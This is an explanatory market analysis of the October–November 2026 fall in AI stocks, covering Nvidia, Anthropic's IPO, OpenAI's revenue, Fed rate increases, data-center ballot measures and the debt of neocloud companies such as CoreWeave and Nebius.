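Nvidia reported excellent results on 17 November. Quarterly revenue more than doubled to nearly $116 billion, and the company raised its revenue outlook for 2027. The shares still slipped 2.9% afterward, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia's revenue doubled to $116 billion and shares still fell 2.9%* (2026). That was a small move for a stock that had been swinging so widely, which suggests the results neither frightened nor reassured investors.

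The 14% fall came on Friday 20 November. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, connects it with the scandal around Huang, doubts about whether AI spending could last, and a Reuters report that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was investigating Nvidia's accounting. He also mentions pressure in Congress for tighter controls on chip exports. Only the Reuters report was new that day, so it is the most likely trigger. The report of a late filing on 4 December hurt the shares again, although bad news about OpenAI came out at the same time.

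The accounting report cannot fully explain the selling, because the chip index fell 10.7% on 20 November and the SEC was not investigating every company in it. Some of those losses probably came from Trump's threat to tax data centers built abroad. Others may have occurred because investors judge the whole industry's health by Nvidia's sales. If they could not trust those sales, they had less reason to trust forecasts for Nvidia's suppliers and rivals. "Right now the market is selling first and asking questions later," wrote Michael Monaghan of the investment firm Founder ETFs, quoted by Bomey.

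The investigation weakens the best piece of evidence for strong AI demand, at least until Nvidia files its full accounts, though it is not a finding that the company did anything wrong. The buyers' accounts offer a partial check. Alphabet and Amazon alone reported $127 billion of capital spending for July to September, which confirms that two of the industry's largest customers were spending on the scale that Nvidia's sales imply. It does not confirm Nvidia's $116 billion, because much of the spending went on buildings, power equipment and chips that the two companies designed themselves.

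Nvidia could also lose business even if AI demand keeps growing. Amazon said customers' commitments to use its chips had increased more than twentyfold in a year, and it plans to offer its Trainium AI chips outside its own cloud by the end of 2027. By 28 November, Nvidia's shares were down 26% for the month and heading for their worst month since April 2022, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation* (2026).

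### Anthropic sold shares at the worst point of the correction

Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, let investors buy shares in an AI developer directly. On 18 November the company priced its shares at $83, above the range it had proposed. It raised $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls the amount a record, ahead of the $75 billion that the rocket company SpaceX raised in June. SpaceX's total later reached $85.7 billion, when the banks running the sale used their option to sell extra shares, so Anthropic's record applies only to the amount first raised.

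Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on Thursday 19 November, 34% above the offer price, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They peaked at $115.10 soon afterward and closed at just over $97, still 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). On Friday they fell another 8.5% to $88.91, a fifth below Thursday's opening price.

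Mark Hackett, chief market strategist at the financial company Nationwide, called Anthropic's listing a "sentiment inflection point" that dragged other AI stocks lower. That may describe the mood on 20 November, but later trading suggests investors viewed Anthropic more favourably. By 4 December the shares were 45% above the offer price, or about $120 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). They had gained around 35% in two weeks, while the Nasdaq Composite had gained 7%. On 4 December they were roughly flat, even as the neocloud CoreWeave fell 12%.

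So investors were still willing to pay a very high price for an AI company whose growth they believed in. But the price is a less reliable measure of Anthropic's value than it looks, because the $81.3 billion the company raised is only about 5% of its $1.5 trillion valuation. When so few of a company's shares are available to trade, a few eager buyers or sellers can move the price a lot.

### OpenAI's sales stopped growing in the autumn

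On the evening of 3 December, *The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had ended November with annualized revenue of about $50 billion. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal fourth-quarter target, which implies that the target was around $62 billion. Consumers and businesses had both spent less than expected in October and November, according to Faisal's (2026) summary, *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles*. The newspaper's sources largely blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model.

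Annualized revenue is an estimate of what a company would earn in a year if its current pace continued, usually made by scaling the revenue of a month or a quarter up to 12 months. According to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), OpenAI combines income from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the figure. Because the company is private, outsiders cannot check the figure against published accounts.

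"Stalled" makes OpenAI's position sound somewhat worse than it is. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, up nearly 50% from the second quarter and almost triple that of a year earlier, according to 杨 (2026), in *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标*. If revenue holds at a pace of $50 billion a year until the end of December, the fourth-quarter total will be $12.5 billion, still about 25% higher than the third. The slowdown would show up in the quarterly totals only in early 2027.

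But OpenAI needs fast growth more than most companies do. Its adjusted operating margin was −109% in the third quarter, meaning it spent about $2.09 for each dollar of revenue, down from $2.50 in the second quarter. Landymore puts the third-quarter operating loss at $13.5 billion. OpenAI also expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, more than it had planned, and was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after reducing both the amount and the valuation it sought. Faisal gives the reduced valuation as $1.25 trillion, less than Anthropic's at its listing.

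A person familiar with OpenAI's finances told *Fortune* that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet. If OpenAI can spend all of that, the money would last nearly three years at the 2026 rate. The larger doubt is whether OpenAI can meet its long-term commitments, which it made expecting its sales to keep rising steeply. It has promised Oracle alone $300 billion.

OpenAI responded that its advertising business was "scaling rapidly", that it saw new opportunities in cybersecurity, and that annualized revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter. It also told Forlini that most of AI's economic potential was still to come. In these statements, OpenAI did not dispute the $50 billion figure or the missed target. The growth in business revenue came before the two months in question.

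### Were customers leaving AI, or only leaving OpenAI?

If people and businesses were losing interest in AI, the whole chain of spending would be in danger. If they were instead moving from OpenAI to its rivals, most of the chips and data centers would still be used, and OpenAI and the companies that depend on its contracts would bear most of the losses.

Other evidence also points to a move to rivals. Forlini reports that Anthropic had won many business customers and that a new Google model was gaining market share. Several early testers of GPT-6.2 said publicly that they disliked it, and one did not recommend it over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. Complaints like these come from people who still want AI and are choosing between suppliers.

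Cloud results were also strong. Google Cloud's operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion, so it was not growing by selling computing power at a loss. AWS's growth has accelerated for six quarters in a row. Its Fortune 500 customers spent nearly seven times as much as a year earlier on Bedrock, a service that offers AI models from many developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Jassy expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would nearly double its sales in two years.

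He can point to a backlog of $578 billion, more than twice as large as a year earlier and equal to about three years of AWS's current revenue. But the value of a backlog depends on the customers, and by Cembalest's estimate OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for about half of the large cloud providers' total backlog early in the year. Amazon's list of new AWS agreements also includes OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Oracle, all of which sell AI services or equipment or spend heavily on them. Orders from banks, drug companies and shops would be better evidence that AI is earning money outside the industry, but Amazon does not say how much of the backlog they make up.

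The reporting dates also weaken the case for strong demand. Alphabet's and Amazon's results only run to 30 September, just before OpenAI's sales stopped growing. Nvidia's quarter ended in late October, but many of its sales came from orders placed months earlier. These reports therefore can't rule out a wider slowdown in October and November. Oracle's next results, for the quarter that ended on 30 November, should be the first from a hyperscaler to cover both months.

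## How much did interest rates and the midterm elections matter?

Neither interest rates nor the midterm elections can explain most of the fall in AI stocks. Fear of new limits on data centers caused the Nasdaq's worst day, 5 November, but the index recovered four fifths of that loss within four sessions. Rising rates had most of their effect between 17 and 19 November, when they hurt the wider market more than AI stocks.

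### Why higher rates hurt distant profits most

A share is a claim on a company's future profits. Money due in the future is worth less than money today, because an investor who has it today can earn interest on it. If a safe bond pays 4% a year, $67.60 grows to about $100 in ten years, so a promise of $100 in ten years is worth about $67.60 now. If the bond pays 5%, the same promise is worth only $61.40:

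100 / 1.04¹⁰ ≈ 67.6

100 / 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 61.4

The ten-year promise has lost about 9% of its value, though the sum promised is the same. A one-year promise loses only about 1%, while a 20-year promise loses 17%. Investors demand a higher return on shares than on safe bonds, but the loss is nearly the same. If the required return rises from 9% to 10%, the ten-year promise loses 8.7% of its value.

A rise in rates should therefore hurt a company that expects to earn most of its profits in the 2030s more than a soap maker that earns about the same every year. OpenAI and the neoclouds are clearly the first kind of company. Nvidia and the memory chip makers fit less well because they were already making very large profits, though their share prices also assumed years of growth.

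Higher rates also raise the return a new data center has to earn. *The AI Selloff Meets Election Day* (Remsburg, 2026) quotes Luke Lango's rough estimates of the return on each new dollar of AI spending: about 19% at Microsoft, 12% at Alphabet, 9% to 10% at Amazon and 8% at Meta. Lango compares these with a cost of capital (the return that lenders and shareholders require) of 9% to 10%. If that cost rose by one percentage point, Amazon's new spending would no longer pay for itself, while Microsoft's still would by a wide margin. Lango was recommending AI stocks at the time, and outsiders can only guess at these returns, but his figures suggest that some hyperscalers had little room for higher rates.

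### The Federal Reserve under Kevin Warsh

The Federal Reserve (the Fed) sets a target range for the federal funds rate, which banks charge one another for overnight loans. Investors set the yields on Treasuries, the US government's bonds, by buying and selling them based partly on what they expect the Fed to do.

On 29 July the Fed's rate-setting committee voted 9 to 3 to keep its target rate at 3.5% to 3.75% (Federal Reserve statement, 2026). All three dissenters wanted an increase. Before the meeting, investors had already fully priced in a rise by September, according to a Federal Reserve summary of market conditions. Axios' *Fed's Warsh under pressure to clarify message* (2026) reports that long-term yields rose sharply after the meeting.

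Kevin Warsh, who had become Fed chair in May, addressed the doubts on 28 August at the annual conference of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. In his speech, *In Our Time* (Warsh, 2026), he said that consumer prices had risen 3.7% in 12 months on the Fed's preferred measure, against a target of 2%. The problem went well beyond oil, as prices had risen by more than 3% in 54% of the 199 categories of goods and services, compared with 32% in the two decades before the pandemic. He said "we have work to do" unless underlying inflation was clearly falling toward the target.

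Warsh refused to say when the Fed might raise rates. He rejects forward guidance, the practice of signaling future rate decisions in advance, except in a crisis. He argues that it leads investors to watch the Fed while the Fed watches market prices, so both may miss a real change in the economy. Traders still took the speech as a signal, and the odds of a September increase jumped. Analysts at the bank ING wrote that his words "smacked of forward guidance", according to Semafor's *Fed chair Warsh’s Jackson Hole speech eases investor fears* (2026).

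On 16 September the committee voted unanimously to raise the target by a quarter of a percentage point, to between 3.75% and 4%. *The Fed just delivered a unanimous rate hike* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that this was the first increase since 2023 and that futures prices had implied a 93% chance of it the day before. The median official expected one more increase in 2026 and no change in 2027. AI stocks peaked three weeks later, so the September increase did not start the fall on its own.

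On 28 October the committee voted 10 to 2 to leave rates unchanged, although consumer prices had risen 3.7% in the year to September. Warsh said that the Fed's "monetary medicine" was starting to work, but that officials had reached no firm conclusions. Before the meeting, traders had put the odds of a December increase at 78%, according to *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented* (Gioino, 2026).

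Expectations of further rate increases strengthened in November. On 10 November Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, said he was leaning toward a quarter-point increase in December, and that officials should consider half a point if core inflation for October was around 0.3% or higher. The minutes of the October meeting, published on 18 November, showed that nearly all participants thought further increases could be appropriate. EconoTimes' *Fed Debate Widens as Warsh Rejects Routine Forward Guidance* (2026) cites the Bank of America economist Aditya Bhave, who thought Warsh's silence might be encouraging his colleagues to speak more forcefully. By 20 November, investors had fully priced in a December increase and saw a nearly 70% chance of another in January.

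In early December, investors expected a quarter-point rate increase on 9 December and two more in 2027, according to the economist Robin Brooks. President Trump said rates should fall instead. *How Will Markets Trade the Fed?* (Brooks, 2026) calls the increases a mistake and warns of a repeat of December 2018, when the Fed raised rates, the S&P 500 fell sharply and the Fed soon reversed course. Melissa Cohn, a mortgage executive quoted in *Fed rate hike all but certain* (Once, 2026), argued that if the Fed didn't raise rates, bond investors would lose confidence in it and push long-term rates up. The rise in yields after the July meeting gives her argument some support, though it doesn't show that the economy needed higher rates.

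### Yields fell during the first month of selling

AI stocks fell in the first month as Treasury yields fell, the opposite of what would be expected if rising yields had driven the selling. On 6 October, when the Nasdaq set its record, yields were close to their highest levels in decades. On 5 November, with the Nasdaq nearly 12% below its record, investors looking for safety pushed the ten-year yield to its lowest level since 9 September, as Almazora reports.

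Yields then rose again. In the first week of November, the ten-year yield was 4.84% and the two-year yield, which follows expectations of Fed policy more closely, was 4.46%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *2-Year Treasury Yield Drops 12 Basis Points to 4.46% After Jobs Data* (2026). By 3 December, the ten-year yield had reached 5.07% and the two-year yield 4.86%, according to the Chinese financial outlet Yicai's *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026). Yet the Nasdaq closed that day about 2% above its level of 5 November. Stocks were also rebounding on 1 December as the ten-year yield climbed back above 5% (Once, *10-year Treasury yield pushes back above 5%*, 2026).

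Yields also changed little compared with share prices. A rise from 4.84% to 5.07% lowers the value of $100 due in ten years by about 2%. Even if all the profits of the Nasdaq's companies were ten years away, a rise of a full percentage point would account for only about half of the index's 18% fall.

On 4 December, the fall in AI shares lowered bond yields more than that morning's surprisingly weak jobs report did, according to 中财网's *非农意外转负 AI股暴跌才是美债收益率下行主因* (2026), a Chinese market report. The ten-year yield hardly reacted to the jobs report and fell further only after the stock market had opened and AI shares had dropped.

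This comparison probably understates the role of rates. When frightened investors buy Treasuries, yields fall, which can hide the harm high rates are already doing. High rates also hurt companies that need new loans, even after rates stop rising. Reuters dates worries about neoclouds' financing to the rise in rates late in the summer, well before the stock market peaked.

Interest rates were also partly a result of the AI boom. Warsh estimated that AI construction accounted for more than half of the year's growth in business investment, and Roytburg notes that it was raising the price of the equipment it needed. In the short run, this spending was adding to the inflation that the Fed was trying to bring down, though Trump administration officials argued that AI would eventually lower inflation by making the economy more productive. The October minutes also mention the rapid growth of AI-related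 debt as a risk, because lenders could lose money if the investments disappoint.

The best evidence that rates hurt stocks is the broad selling of 17 to 19 November, when the Dow fell almost twice as much as the Nasdaq in percentage terms.

### What the election changed for data centers

On 3 November voters in ten states decided at least 41 local measures on data centers, 21 of them in Ohio, according to a count Remsburg cites from the election website Ballotpedia. Oreskovic reports that voters overwhelmingly backed measures and candidates that sought to curb construction. Many of the winning candidates had promised to limit building or regulate the industry more strictly. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, who sits with the Democrats, had called for a national moratorium.

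Local opponents complain that data centers strain power grids and water supplies. Oreskovic quotes Simeon Wallis of Aprio Wealth Management as saying that Texas, Georgia and Ohio worried investors most. Of these, Texas probably matters most. Economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that local pauses could affect about 45% of planned US data center capacity, according to 华尔街见闻's *美股科技股重挫后，高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积* (2026), a Chinese summary of the bank's research. The summary also gives a figure of 25% for Texas but doesn't make clear whether that is a share of the 45% or of all planned capacity, in which case Texas would make up more than half of the capacity at risk.

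A building pause would affect chipmakers only after a delay, because a company needs permits before it can build but installs most of its chips when the building and its power supply are nearly ready. Sites already under construction would still need chips in 2027, so lost permits would mainly reduce orders in 2028 and later.

Even sales lost as late as 2028 could greatly change a chipmaker's prospects. A hypothetical company that sells only to new US data centers might expect sales of $130 billion in 2027 and $160 billion in 2028. If 30% of the 2028 projects stopped, its sales that year would be $112 billion. Investors who had expected 23% growth would now expect a 14% decline. Real chipmakers are less exposed because they sell worldwide and also sell replacement chips for existing data centers.

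Analysts at the Swiss bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put around 30% of the US data center capacity expected to open in 2028 at risk. Reuters reported the estimate on 5 November but did not explain how UBS reached it. The estimate covers only new capacity, and "at risk" includes projects that might go ahead after a delay. If half of the capacity at risk opened on time, the loss in 2028 would be 15%, and some of that capacity would open in 2029.

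Dan Ives, an analyst at Yorkville Ives who is usually optimistic about technology shares, counted sites instead. He estimated that at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centers planned in the United States (80 to 100 sites) would now be canceled, and that up to 20% (160 to 200) could face a much longer approval process. The two shares add up to 30%, but the match with UBS means little because Ives counts small and giant sites equally and does not limit his list to 2028.

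Ives assumed that the election results would slow approvals, especially in Texas. He still expected the big technology companies' capital spending to exceed $1 trillion in 2027, but he now expected growth to peak that year instead of in 2028 or 2029. He was predicting a slower boom, a much milder outcome than the collapse that some of the day's share prices seemed to imply.

### Was the fear of a building pause reasonable?

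Federal law had not changed, and Goldman's economists thought the election was unlikely to change it. A new law would need votes from both parties in the Senate and would have to survive a presidential veto. The economists expected local pauses to be short.

The fear was still reasonable, because state and local governments can block a data center without Congress. Bruce Zaro of Granite Wealth Management told Reuters that officials had approved a number of data centers, but that many more still needed permits, which would be difficult to get. The size of the loss therefore depends on many local decisions, most of which officials had not yet made when investors sold.

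Companies could also build data centers abroad. On 4 November Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said that building in the United States would be harder and that every hyperscaler was now considering foreign sites. If they moved, chipmakers would keep most of their sales, while American builders and power suppliers would lose business. On 20 November Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centers abroad, which made moving less attractive.

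The losses on 5 November fit a fear of less data center construction in general better than a fear about American sites alone. Applied Digital, Cipher Digital and IREN, which operate data centers, each fell more than 14% during the day, which either fear could explain. But the turbine maker GE Vernova fell only about 6% and the nuclear plant operator Constellation Energy about 3%, while the chip index closed down more than 12%. Chipmakers can sell to data centers abroad much more easily than an American nuclear plant can. Investors were probably expecting less AI spending overall, or selling the shares that had gained most.

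Some of the day's losses had other causes. Qualcomm fell 11% after its smartphone chip sales missed forecasts. Tesla fell 9% and SpaceX 11.4% in afternoon trading. Both are Elon Musk companies, and he had spent nearly half a billion dollars supporting Republicans.

The election also brought some good news for companies outside AI. Brent crude, the international oil benchmark, fell as much as 20% that week on hopes that Trump would be less willing to escalate the war with Iran. Cheaper oil eases inflation and the pressure for higher rates, which helps explain why the Dow jumped on 4 November while chip stocks fell.

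The election also came too late to explain the start of the decline. The Nasdaq lost about 5.2% in October, its worst month since March 2025, and the chip index lost more than 15%, according to Remsburg. Alphabet and Meta were more than 20% below their highs before the vote on 3 November. The worst days of late October followed results from Alphabet, Amazon and Intel. Some investors may have sold early because they expected the Democrats to win, but investors who had fully prepared for the election would not have panicked on 5 November.

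### How much each cause can explain

The table divides the fall from the 6 October record to the 20 November low into six periods and shows the close-to-close change in index points for each.

| Period | Nasdaq Composite | S&P 500 | Main news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 Oct to 4 Nov | −1,863 | −130 | OpenAI's revenue; Alphabet's, Amazon's and Intel's results |
| 5 Nov | −1,422 | −335 | Election and data centers |
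| 6 to 11 Nov | +1,151 | +265 | Rebound |
| 12 to 16 Nov | −956 | −202 | Huang's resignation (Nvidia reinstated him on 23 Nov); worry before Nvidia's results |
| 17 to 19 Nov | −631 | −241 | Interest rates; software losses |
| 20 Nov | −1,261 | −266 | Nvidia's accounting; Trump's tax threat |
| Whole period | −4,982 | −909 | |

The loss on 5 November equals 29% of the Nasdaq's total fall and 37% of the S&P 500's. If the rebound that followed corrected that day's panic, the election's lasting effect was only about 5% of the Nasdaq's fall and 8% of the S&P 500's. The true effect probably lies between these figures, because some of the rebound may have been unrelated to data centers.

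If interest rates caused all the losses from 17 to 19 November, they account for at most 13% of the Nasdaq's fall and 27% of the S&P 500's. Some of the losses on 17 November came from software companies' own troubles. But these figures leave out any harm that rates did in October by making it harder for neoclouds to borrow.

The other three losing periods, when news about AI companies dominated, account for about four fifths of the Nasdaq's fall and two thirds of the S&P 500's, if the rebound is subtracted from the election loss. These fractions are rough because they assign each period a single cause. The first period, for example, includes 4 November, when chip stocks fell after the vote, and the last includes Trump's threat. But news about AI companies would still be the largest cause of the Nasdaq's decline if a few hundred points were assigned to a different cause.

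## Why did neocloud stocks fall furthest?

Neocloud stocks fell furthest because neoclouds have promised customers far more computing power than they can fund from their own income. They depend on lenders, customers and new shareholders for the rest of the money, and in October investors began to doubt that neoclouds could raise enough at a cost they could afford. By midday on 24 November, CoreWeave had lost about 53% of its value since 7 October and Nebius about 64%. The Nasdaq Composite closed that day 14% below its record.

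Debt, which most coverage blamed, explains a good deal of the fall in neocloud stocks. Something else must have mattered too, because CoreWeave owes several times as much as Nebius and its stock fell less.

### How a neocloud makes money, and how it can lose it

A neocloud first signs a contract with a customer such as Microsoft or Meta, which agrees to rent a certain amount of computing power for several years from a set date. The neocloud borrows against the contract, offering the future rent and the chips as security. It then buys the chips and builds a data center or leases space in one. The customer starts paying rent only once the site has power, the chips are running and the customer has accepted them.

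Over the next few years, the neocloud uses the rent to pay the interest and repay the loan. When the contract ends, it owns chips that are several years old and has to rent them out again at whatever price it can get. If it still owes money, it also has to find lenders willing to refinance the debt.

Suppose a neocloud builds a $10 billion site with $8 billion of debt and $2 billion from its shareholders. A customer pays $3 billion a year for five years, and power, staff and repairs cost $500 million a year, which leaves $2.5 billion a year. At 8% interest, repaying the loan in five equal yearly payments takes about $2 billion a year. Shareholders keep the remaining $500 million, so over five years they receive $2.5 billion on their $2 billion investment. That is a thin return, and much of their profit depends on what the site can still earn in its sixth year.

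Fairly ordinary setbacks would wipe out the return:

| Setback | Effect |
|---|---|
| The site opens six months late | About $320 million of interest builds up before any rent arrives |
| The loan costs 16% instead of 8% | Loan payments rise to $2.44 billion a year, leaving shareholders about $60 million |
| The customer leaves after three years and the next one pays 30% less | The site earns $1.6 billion a year, $400 million less than the loan payments |
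| The only customer stops paying | The site earns nothing until the neocloud finds another one |

Delays are especially dangerous for neoclouds because they contract for power much faster than they can use it. At the end of September, CoreWeave had more than 4.6 gigawatts under contract but only about 1.7 gigawatts running, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub newsletter, 2026). Over the previous three months, it had added more than 900 megawatts of contracts but only about 200 megawatts of running capacity.

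Neoclouds also depend on very few customers. Three customers supplied 59% of Nebius's revenue in the second quarter (24%, 21% and 14%), according to *How These Growth Stories Became Cautionary Debt Tales* (Sirois, 2026). One canceled contract could eliminate a large share of revenue.

### How borrowing magnifies a loss

A company's equity is the value of its assets minus its debts, and it belongs to the shareholders. The imaginary neocloud has $10 billion of assets and $8 billion of debt, so its equity is $2 billion. If the assets fall 10% to $9 billion, the debt is still $8 billion, so the equity halves to $1 billion. A 20% fall would reduce the equity to zero.

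In general, the percentage loss of equity equals the percentage loss of assets multiplied by the ratio of assets to equity:

10% × (10 / 2) = 50%

A company with no debt would lose only 10%. Borrowing also magnifies gains, which helped neocloud shares on the way up. Nebius's share price had nearly tripled in 2026 by 7 October.

CoreWeave is more exposed than the imaginary company. Sirois puts its debt at 8.94 times its equity. If it had no other liabilities, its assets would be 9.94 times its equity, and a 10% fall in their value would wipe out almost all of the equity. Nebius had $10.34 billion of equity and $17.62 billion of liabilities, so the same fall would wipe out about 27% of its equity.

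These ratios come from the companies' accounts, which record chips at their original cost minus depreciation. Share prices depend on the profits investors expect, so the ratios can't predict how far a stock will fall. Judging by the ratios, CoreWeave should have fallen much further than Nebius, but it didn't.

### CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN compared

IREN is a smaller company that is moving from cryptocurrency mining to AI computing. All three companies reported their July-to-September results in the first half of November.

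CoreWeave's figures below come from *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026). Nebius's results come from 金融界's *股价跳水！Nebius(NBIS.US)全年营收指引不及预期、明年资本开支指引超400亿美元，难缓AI支出融资担忧* (2026). Its spending plan comes from ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд* (2026), and its debt and prepayments come from Sirois. IREN's results and backlog come from EconoTimes' *IREN Reports $200 Million in AI Cloud Revenue as Mining Income Slips* (2026). IREN's debt and unfunded spending, and the share prices on 24 November, come from *IREN Sinks 15%, CoreWeave Tumbles 14% as Neocloud Stocks Backtrack Monday's Rally* (Moadel, 2026). The customers are those each company announced large contracts with in 2025 or earlier.

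| | CoreWeave | Nebius | IREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.66 billion | $981 million | $228 million |
| Net loss | $709 million | $37.5 million | $263 million |
| Debt | $46.9 billion | $10.1 billion in June | About $4 billion after subtracting cash |
| Promised by customers | $132.5 billion of contracts | More than $9 billion of prepayments expected in 2026 | $20.3 billion of contracts |
| Spending | $37–39 billion in 2026 | $40–45 billion in 2027 | $6 billion still without funding |
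| Large customers | OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft | Microsoft, Meta | Microsoft |
| Share price, midday 24 November | $41.69 | $85.50 | $12.46 |
| Fall in share price | 53% since 7 October | 64% since 7 October | 50% in a month |

Revenue was growing very fast at all three companies. Nebius's revenue was up 571% from a year earlier, and CoreWeave's was up 168%. IREN's AI revenue rose from $71 million to $200 million in one quarter, according to 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)Q1 AI云收入环比暴增182% 200亿美元订单积压在手* (2026).

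CoreWeave and Nebius both paid more in interest than they made in operating profit. CoreWeave made an operating profit of $207 million and paid $846 million in interest, up from $310 million a year earlier. Nebius made $50.4 million and paid $112.5 million. Nebius's loss also included a one-off cost of $49.5 million to persuade investors to exchange their convertible notes, a type of bond, for shares. The exchange reduces Nebius's debt but leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company.

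CoreWeave was also spending far more cash than it brought in. Its free cash flow was −$7.5 billion in the third quarter, after −$5.7 billion in the second and −$4.7 billion in the first, according to Global Data Center Hub. At the third quarter's rate, the $6.4 billion of cash it held in June would have lasted less than three months without new funding. Operations brought in about $2 billion, but that depended on $2.1 billion in advance payments from customers.

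When investors sold neocloud shares because they doubted the companies could raise money, the lower share prices made the shortage of money worse. Nebius had raised about $2.8 billion earlier in the year by selling 12.7 million shares at roughly $220 each. The same number of shares would have raised about $1.1 billion at the 24 November price. CoreWeave set up a program to sell up to 35 million shares, which would have raised about $3.1 billion at its 7 October price but only $1.5 billion at its 24 November price.

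### From the first selloff to the doubts about CoreWeave

The selling began on 8 October. By early afternoon CoreWeave was down 7%, Nebius 6% and Oracle 5%, while a fund of cloud computing companies was down only 0.9% and one tracking the Nasdaq-100 about 1%. *CoreWeave Sinks 7% as Financed AI Buildout Names Sell Off* (Moadel, 2026) attributes the larger falls to the three companies' heavy borrowing for their AI buildout.

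But the report that OpenAI's sales were lower than investors had believed came out the same day. OpenAI is a major customer of CoreWeave and Oracle, so that report could have produced much the same pattern. The two explanations also overlap, because a company with large debts is at greater risk from a customer that may not be able to pay.

The research firm Gartner added to the unease with a prediction about neoclouds' survival. Such a forecast contains no new facts about a company's accounts, so it probably mattered less than what was happening to CoreWeave's debt.

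On 14 October, concerns about that debt pulled down the shares of Oracle and other neoclouds, according to *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026). The next day, *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (DiMauro, 2026) reported that investors were buying protection against a default by CoreWeave or Oracle.

By the morning of 5 November, before that day's rout, CoreWeave had lost 45% of its value in a month and Nebius 39%.

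### CoreWeave's bonds and default insurance

CoreWeave sold bonds in June at a yield of 9.675%. By mid-October, those bonds yielded about 15% (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny*, 2026). The average yield on high-yield bonds, which come from companies with weaker credit ratings, was 8.41% at the time (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise*, 2026).

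By 6 November the yield on a CoreWeave bond due in 2032 was above 16%, according to *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (Owen, 2026). A bond's yield rises when its price falls. This one pays 9.625% of its face value a year, so a yield of 16% implies a price of roughly 78 cents on the dollar.

The higher yield indicates what investors would want for lending CoreWeave more money, but it doesn't raise the company's payments on bonds it has already sold. Global Data Center Hub puts the average cost of CoreWeave's debt at 7.9%. If the company had to refinance $10 billion of that debt at 16%, its interest bill would rise by about $810 million a year, nearly as much as it paid in interest in the whole third quarter.

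CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said on 10 November that it did not plan to sell more unsecured debt at the parent company at those yields through 2027. Unsecured lenders have no claim on particular chips or contracts if the borrower fails. CoreWeave was instead arranging a loan tied to customer contracts, and Dina reports that early talks pointed to a yield of 7% to 7.5%.

If lenders agree to that price, CoreWeave would be paying about 7% when its lenders have a direct claim on customers' rent, and 16% when they have to rely on whatever is left. That gap would suggest that lenders are fairly confident the customers behind the 7% loan will pay, but much less confident that CoreWeave as a whole can carry its debts.

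A credit default swap (CDS) is a contract that insures against a borrower's default. Its price is a yearly fee in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, of the amount insured. The price of a five-year CDS on CoreWeave peaked above 1,140 basis points in mid-October, according to *What CoreWeave's CDS spike means for AI debt* (Owen, 2026). Gavan Nolan of S&P Global Market Intelligence said that a price of 1,000 basis points or more is generally a sign of credit distress.

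The price reached a record 1,314 basis points on 25 November, five days after the stock indexes had hit their lows. At that price it costs $1.314 million a year to insure $10 million of CoreWeave's debt. *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Credit Default Swaps Signal 68% Default Risk* (Prior, 2026) translates this into a probability of default, and a standard calculation gives nearly the same number. It assumes that lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, so the insurer would have to pay out the other 60%. The yearly fee of 13.14% then matches a default risk of about 22% a year:

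0.1314 / 0.60 ≈ 0.219

Over five years, the probability of at least one default is:

1 − e^(−0.219 × 5) ≈ 0.67

The true risk is probably lower than two in three. Sellers of the swaps charge more than the loss they expect. Some buyers may also use CoreWeave's swaps to protect against trouble across the AI industry, because the company is among the best-known borrowers, and that demand would push up the price. Still, neither effect is likely to raise the price of swaps on a safe company to 1,314 basis points.

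### Better results, and another fall

CoreWeave's November results lifted its shares only briefly. They rose more than 5% in late trading on 10 November after the company beat revenue forecasts and raised its own. Chief executive Michael Intrator told analysts that most of the money CoreWeave needed in 2027 would come from customers' prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia. One analyst still called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business".

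Nebius also beat forecasts on 12 November, but its shares fell before the market opened. Its full-year revenue forecast had disappointed investors, and it planned to spend at least $40 billion in 2027, more than ten times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

On the evening of 5 November, IREN had reported that it expected to reach $4 billion of annualized AI revenue in January, or possibly late February, 2027, instead of by the end of 2026 as it had planned. InTickers' *IREN Limited (IREN) Stock Analysis* attributes the delay to design changes requested by a customer and to the timing of supplies. A two-month delay in adding the remaining $3 billion of annualized revenue would cost IREN about $500 million in revenue, more than twice the $228 million it earned in the quarter.

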